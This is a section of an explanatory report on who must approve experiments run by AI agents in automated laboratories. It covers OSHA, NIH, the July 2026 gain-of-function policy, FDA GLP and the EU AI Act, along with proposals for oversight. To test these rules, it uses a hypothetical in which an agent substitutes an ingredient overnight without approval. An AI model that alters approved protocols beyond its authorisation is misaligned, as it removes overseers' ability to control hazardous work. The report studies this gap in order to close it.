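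## Who must sign off under existing rules, and what has been proposed

A laboratory can choose to have a named person approve its experiments, but the law or the funder requires this for some kinds of work. The main US rules depend on the study's materials, funding or purpose, and they apply the same way whether a chemist or an AI agent wrote the protocol.

### Hazardous chemicals

The rule that covers the most laboratories, 29 CFR 1910.1450 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), protects workers from hazardous chemicals. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, enforces it. An employer whose laboratory staff use hazardous chemicals must have a written chemical hygiene plan that describes the procedures and equipment that protect staff. The plan must also state when an operation needs prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates.

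Every laboratory under this rule therefore needs a policy on approval, but the employer sets its terms. One company might require approval for any work with a highly toxic gas, and another only for new procedures. The provision on prior approval does not require the approver to be a chemist. The employer must appoint a qualified chemical hygiene officer to give technical guidance on the plan, but someone else can approve the experiments.

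The employer must review the plan at least once a year and update it as necessary. If a laboratory connects an agent to its instruments just after a review, the laboratory could work for months under a plan that assumes a person makes every change. Reviewing the plan before the agent starts would be safer.

The rule applies whatever the source of funding, so a start-up has the same duty as a university. It does not cover production processes or work in containers too large for one person to handle easily and safely, which fall under other OSHA standards. It also excludes laboratory work in which employees could not be exposed to the chemicals, such as using a commercial pregnancy test kit. The owner of an enclosed robotic laboratory might claim this exclusion, but the claim would be weak if staff loaded reagents and removed waste, as they did at AutoDNA.

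The rule protects employees, so it does not help a hobbyist working alone at home. It also does not address what a product could do outside the building. The rule dates from 1990 and remains in force. OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* lists no amendment after March 2012.

### Modified DNA and the biosafety committee

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has guidelines for work with synthesised or recombined DNA and RNA. An institution that does such work with NIH support must have an institutional biosafety committee. For some experiments, the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, may not start or modify the work until the committee approves it. For others, the researcher only has to notify the committee.

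The duty applies to the whole institution, so it covers privately funded projects at a university that has NIH support. A company without NIH support does not have to follow the guidelines unless a contract or local law requires it.

NIH released a draft replacement on 19 August 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. A comparison table from NIH (2026) lists the main changes:

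| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Known or potential biohazards to people, including unmodified pathogens and toxins |
| Who can approve | The full committee | The full committee, or one or more members for certain lower-risk work |
| What the institution gives NIH | A registration and annual updates on the committee's membership | A written assurance of compliance, valid for four years once NIH approves it |
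| Who can see incident reports | Anyone who requests them under the Freedom of Information Act | Anyone, on the institution's website |

Delegating approval to one member would help laboratories that use agents, because a small change to low-risk work, such as research with well-characterised cell lines, would no longer have to wait for the full committee. The draft would also require institutions to tell NIH about any failure to obtain or maintain the committee's approval, at every containment level. If an agent took a project beyond what the committee had approved, the institution would probably have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

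Unlike the current guidelines, the draft doesn't cover genetically modified plants or plant pathogens that don't cause disease in people. The comment period ended on 19 October. In slides from June, NIH (2026) said it planned to publish the final policy that fall. The current guidelines apply until the new policy replaces them.

### Research that could make a pathogen more dangerous

In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for research that might make biological agents more dangerous, and called for a new policy. The White House issued the new policy on 20 July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaced a 2024 policy on enhanced pathogens and dual-use research, which is research that someone could misuse.

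The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily. A federal agency may fund a project that could lead to one of these outcomes only after a review confirms that the project does not meet this definition.

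Several people and bodies have to act before such a project can receive money:

1. The principal investigator decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to this in writing.
2. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate, under penalty of law.
3. A review group at the institution, with at least five experts in the life sciences, works with the investigator on a full assessment of the risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks.
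4. A single independent national body reviews the project and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
5. The funding agency makes the decision.

The investigator's duties continue after the project starts. If federally funded work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. If the investigator fails to recognise that this has happened, both the investigator and the institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. An investigator who lets an AI agent choose experiments overnight is still responsible for noticing the change, so the software should pause when a result might meet the definition of such research.

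The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, such as designing an organism, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. But it applies when a proposal includes plans to make a computer-designed agent that would meet either definition. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

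The policy mostly does not apply to institutions that receive no federal money for life sciences. It "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent checks and warns that they may otherwise have trouble getting federal money later. An institution with federal life sciences funding must also evaluate its privately funded projects and, once a year, report any that meet either definition. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take new legislation.

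Separate federal rules cover select agents, which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. The rules apply to private laboratories too, and some experiments need the government's approval in advance.

As of December 2026, only part of the new system is due to be in place. The national review body was due by mid-October, and guidance for institutions was due by mid-November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review groups. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

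Scientists disagree about the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make the rules less clear. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concerns that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

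The new policy is vague partly because it covers more. It moves away from lists, which miss new organisms, and relies on experts to judge whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood".

### Safety studies for the FDA

The clearest rule about signing protocol changes covers safety studies that support applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as those to test or sell a new drug. Most of these studies use animals or cells, and the rule excludes studies in people. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987; 21 CFR Part 58) requires each study to have a study director. The director must be a scientist or other professional with suitable training and experience, and has overall responsibility for the study's conduct and conclusions.

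The sponsor approves the protocol, and the study director signs and dates it. The study director must also sign and date every later change, and the reasons must be recorded. A quality assurance unit independent of the people running the study checks that nobody departed from the protocol without authorisation.

The rule already allows automated data collection, but when data are entered, the laboratory must identify the person responsible for entering them. If someone changes an entry, the record must keep the original and show who made the change, when and why. A laboratory that let an agent run a safety study would need to decide in advance who takes this responsibility.

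The rule remains in force, and eCFR's *§ 58.1 Scope*, current to June 2026, still limits it to studies for FDA applications. The rule excludes basic exploratory work, such as finding out whether a substance has any potential use. The campaigns at Ginkgo, A-Lab and Toronto would fall outside it because none was a safety study. The rule with the strictest sign-off therefore has little effect on most current work in self-driving laboratories.

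### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, including their output, if they were specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies to a system that qualifies for the research exemption.

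The word "sole" limits the exemption. An agent that a university builds only to run its own experiments would probably qualify, but a commercial product that companies use for both research and routine quality control probably would not. A general-purpose language model inside a laboratory agent was not developed only for science, so the model's provider still has duties under other parts of the Act.

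Even without the exemption, Article 14's human-oversight requirement would not apply to many laboratory agents. It covers only high-risk systems, which include systems for listed uses, such as hiring, and safety components of certain regulated products. Planning chemistry experiments is not a listed use. An AI system that keeps a robot arm away from people could be high-risk as a safety component, depending on how the machine is regulated.

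The exemption applies only to the AI Act. European laws on worker safety and genetically modified organisms still cover the experiment itself.

### An agent changes a protocol overnight

Suppose a private US company with no federal funding runs an automated laboratory. A scientist approves a protocol in the afternoon and goes home. At 2 a.m. the agent replaces one ingredient and lengthens a step to improve the yield, and the robots run the new version. Whether the agent should have asked someone depends on the work:

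| What the experiment involves | Who had to approve the change |
|---|---|
| Hazardous chemicals, with a chemical hygiene plan that requires approval for such changes | The employer or the person it designated |
| Hazardous chemicals, with a plan that does not require approval for such changes | Nobody |
| Modified DNA in a harmless microbe | Nobody under the NIH guidelines |
| A pathogen that might become more dangerous | Nobody under the July 2026 policy, but possibly the government if the pathogen is a select agent |
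| A safety study for an FDA application | The study director |
| An early test of whether a possible drug works | Nobody under the FDA rule |

In the second row, the company could still be in trouble if someone was hurt, because the plan has to be capable of protecting employees. In the fifth row, the study director's signature in the morning would document the change but would not by itself solve the problem, because the robots would already have departed from the approved protocol.

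An experiment paid for by a private foundation could need different approvals at a university with federal grants than at a laboratory without them. At the university, the biosafety committee would have to approve changes to any modified-DNA experiment that had needed its approval. The university would also have to check whether pathogen research met the definitions in the July policy, but it would have to report privately funded work only once a year.

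NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close a similar gap in the screening of DNA orders.

The company could narrow its own gap in oversight without new legislation. Its chemical hygiene plan could require a named person to approve any change an agent makes to the ingredients, temperature or scale of a hazardous operation. Software could enforce this by holding the change until that person answers, as it could with an amendment to campaign limits. The plan could also let the agent make changes within ranges a chemist has already approved, so routine work could continue overnight.

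### Licences for users and certificates for developers

Some researchers want rules that apply to AI agents in science regardless of how the research is funded. In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a framework with three parts: human regulation; agent alignment; and agent regulation and environmental feedback.

Regulation of users and developers would work somewhat like the rules for cars. Users would have to take training and pass a test on responsible use to get a licence, and developers would need certification before building these systems. Developers would also keep detailed logs for auditors. Committees with expertise in AI safety would review autonomous research, much as ethics boards review studies involving people.

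Agent alignment means training agents to act safely throughout a series of steps. Tang and colleagues point out that scientists publish what they found but seldom record how they worked, including which tools they used and in what order. They therefore want developers to collect such records and have experts comment on them. An agent would begin with well-understood, low-risk tasks and get more freedom as it met safety targets.

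The third part concerns the agent's surroundings and tools. The agent would simulate the consequences of an action before taking it, then adjust to what happened in the laboratory. Tang and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts might approve each request to use a tool that could cause serious harm. In urgent cases, such as an overheating flask, the agent could choose from actions that people had validated in advance instead of waiting for a committee.

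A licence alone would do little about the overnight change, because a fully trained scientist could still be asleep when it happened. Gradually increasing the agent's freedom would be more useful, because the laboratory could require approval for changes outside the kinds of work the agent had already done reliably.

Tang and colleagues also argue that committees should not rely on researchers to disclose the risks of their own work. This is a reasonable criticism of the July 2026 policy, which begins with the investigator's attestation. Under the policy, funding agencies review the attestations, and each year the national body may audit up to 25% of those that report no concern. If an investigator wrongly reported no concern in four proposals, each with an independent 25% chance of an audit, the chance of at least one audit would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. That might deter deliberate lying,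 but an audit could come too late to prevent an accident.

Tang and colleagues propose that outside auditors see mainly combined and anonymised data, with detailed reviews only for critical safety incidents, to protect companies' research plans. But an auditor looking at combined data would probably not notice one unauthorised change, so the laboratory would have to find it in its own logs.

The framework is a proposal, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to enforce internationally. A laboratory could move to a country that doesn't require licences, or build its own agent from a model that anyone can download.

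### Biosafety for laboratories outside the usual system

The debate about AI and biology has focused on deliberate harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues for giving more attention to accidents. AI is likely to let more people do more ambitious biology, and laboratory accidents are already common, although most have limited consequences.

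GovAI is particularly concerned about "gray zone" laboratories, which work with dangerous materials at the edge of the usual safety system or outside it. They include under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and new companies without biosafety staff. Most intend no harm, but they may not know which precautions they need, or may be unable to afford them.

GovAI argues that protecting these laboratories from accidents also helps against misuse. A laboratory that tracks its materials and trains its staff is more likely to notice a theft or an unauthorised experiment. GovAI sees biosafety as a foundation for other protection, but still wants targeted measures against deliberate attacks.

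The agenda has four priorities:

- Users would need biosafety certification or assurances before they could access AI models with high-risk biological capabilities.
- A central registry would collect incidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
- Insurers, funders and investors would consider a laboratory's biosafety standards before supporting it.
- Self-driving laboratories would have standards for physical containment and conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

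The certification and insurance measures could affect the private company in the overnight example. It has no federal grant to lose, but it probably has an insurer, investors and a contract with an AI provider, and any of these parties could require a named person to approve changes. A hobbyist may have none of these and could run a downloadable model on their own computer, so the measures would be weakest for some of the people GovAI most wants to include.

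If certification is expensive, a small laboratory might choose a less restricted model instead of improving its biosafety. Free training or shared safety staff would make that less likely.

The registry could supply the missing figures on accidents and near misses in automated laboratories, but only if it also counted runs without problems and laboratories trusted that honest reports would not be used mainly to punish them. The NIH draft would put incident reports on public websites, which would be a useful test of whether publicity makes people more careful or less willing to report.

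### Standards for autonomous laboratories

GovAI's proposed standards for self-driving laboratories come closest to covering a case in which an AI agent substitutes an ingredient overnight. A stop condition could pause the experiment whenever the agent made a substitution. The standard would also need to specify who may restart the experiment and what they must check first.

The signed approvals in the Lab Agent Protocol and the software-enforced limits in *Safe-SDL*, both proposed in 2026, could supply parts of such a standard. Neither proposal has legal force, and a laboratory could adopt both and still let someone who doesn't understand the chemistry sign the approvals.

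### Objections about cost, delay and expertise

Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor of preventive medicine at Northwestern University, argues in a Newsday opinion article that claims about the savings from autonomous research often ignore the cost of keeping people involved. They may also ignore the cost of repeating work after an error. The criticism is fair, since a full estimate of the Ginkgo campaign's cost, for example, would include the time of the staff who supported it.

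Hosseini concludes that science does not need autonomous AI tools and would prefer AI that checks and strengthens research done by people. He doubts that built-in safeguards would be enough, because users can bypass them. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's own refusals, but a weaker argument against approval systems that work outside the model, such as the Lab Agent Protocol.

GovAI answers part of the cost objection by arguing that common standards could reduce the pressure on laboratories to cut corners to keep up with competitors. This would work only if the competitors had to meet the standards too. A voluntary standard could put laboratories that follow it at a disadvantage, unless their insurers or customers rewarded them.

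Approval delays are a more serious problem for agents than for people. A request submitted at a random time to a biosafety committee that meets monthly will wait about two weeks on average. The agent in the Toronto study took less than an hour, on average, to submit its next sample. A national review of pathogen research that took the full 90 days would last about half as long as the Ginkgo campaign.

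Tang and colleagues concede that more thorough safety checks make a system slower. The usual answer is to match the delay to the risk. The NIH draft would let one committee member approve some low-risk work, while the July 2026 policy allows a 30-day review for certain emergencies and national security projects. A committee could also approve the limits of a whole campaign in advance. But for research that could start an outbreak, a wait of several months may be justified even if the agent could finish the experiment overnight.

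Finding qualified reviewers may be harder. The July policy requires each institution's review group to have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences but doesn't require anyone who understands AI or laboratory robots. The national body must include a cybersecurity expert and may add people from other relevant fields. A group with no one who knows the equipment could approve a sound biological plan without realising how much of it the agent could change.

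Tang and colleagues would give the main responsibility to institutional review boards with training in AI safety. These boards normally protect people who take part in research, so their members may know little about hazards such as explosive reactions. For biology, adding an automation engineer to the biosafety committee would make more sense. Not every chemistry laboratory must have an equivalent committee, because the OSHA rule requires a chemical hygiene committee only "if appropriate".

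Small laboratories may not be able to recruit such experts, but they could share a committee or pay for an outside reviewer. Someone would also have to be available at night. Otherwise, the safest arrangement is for the software to hold any change that needs approval until morning, and to bring the equipment to a safe state if the experiment cannot wait.
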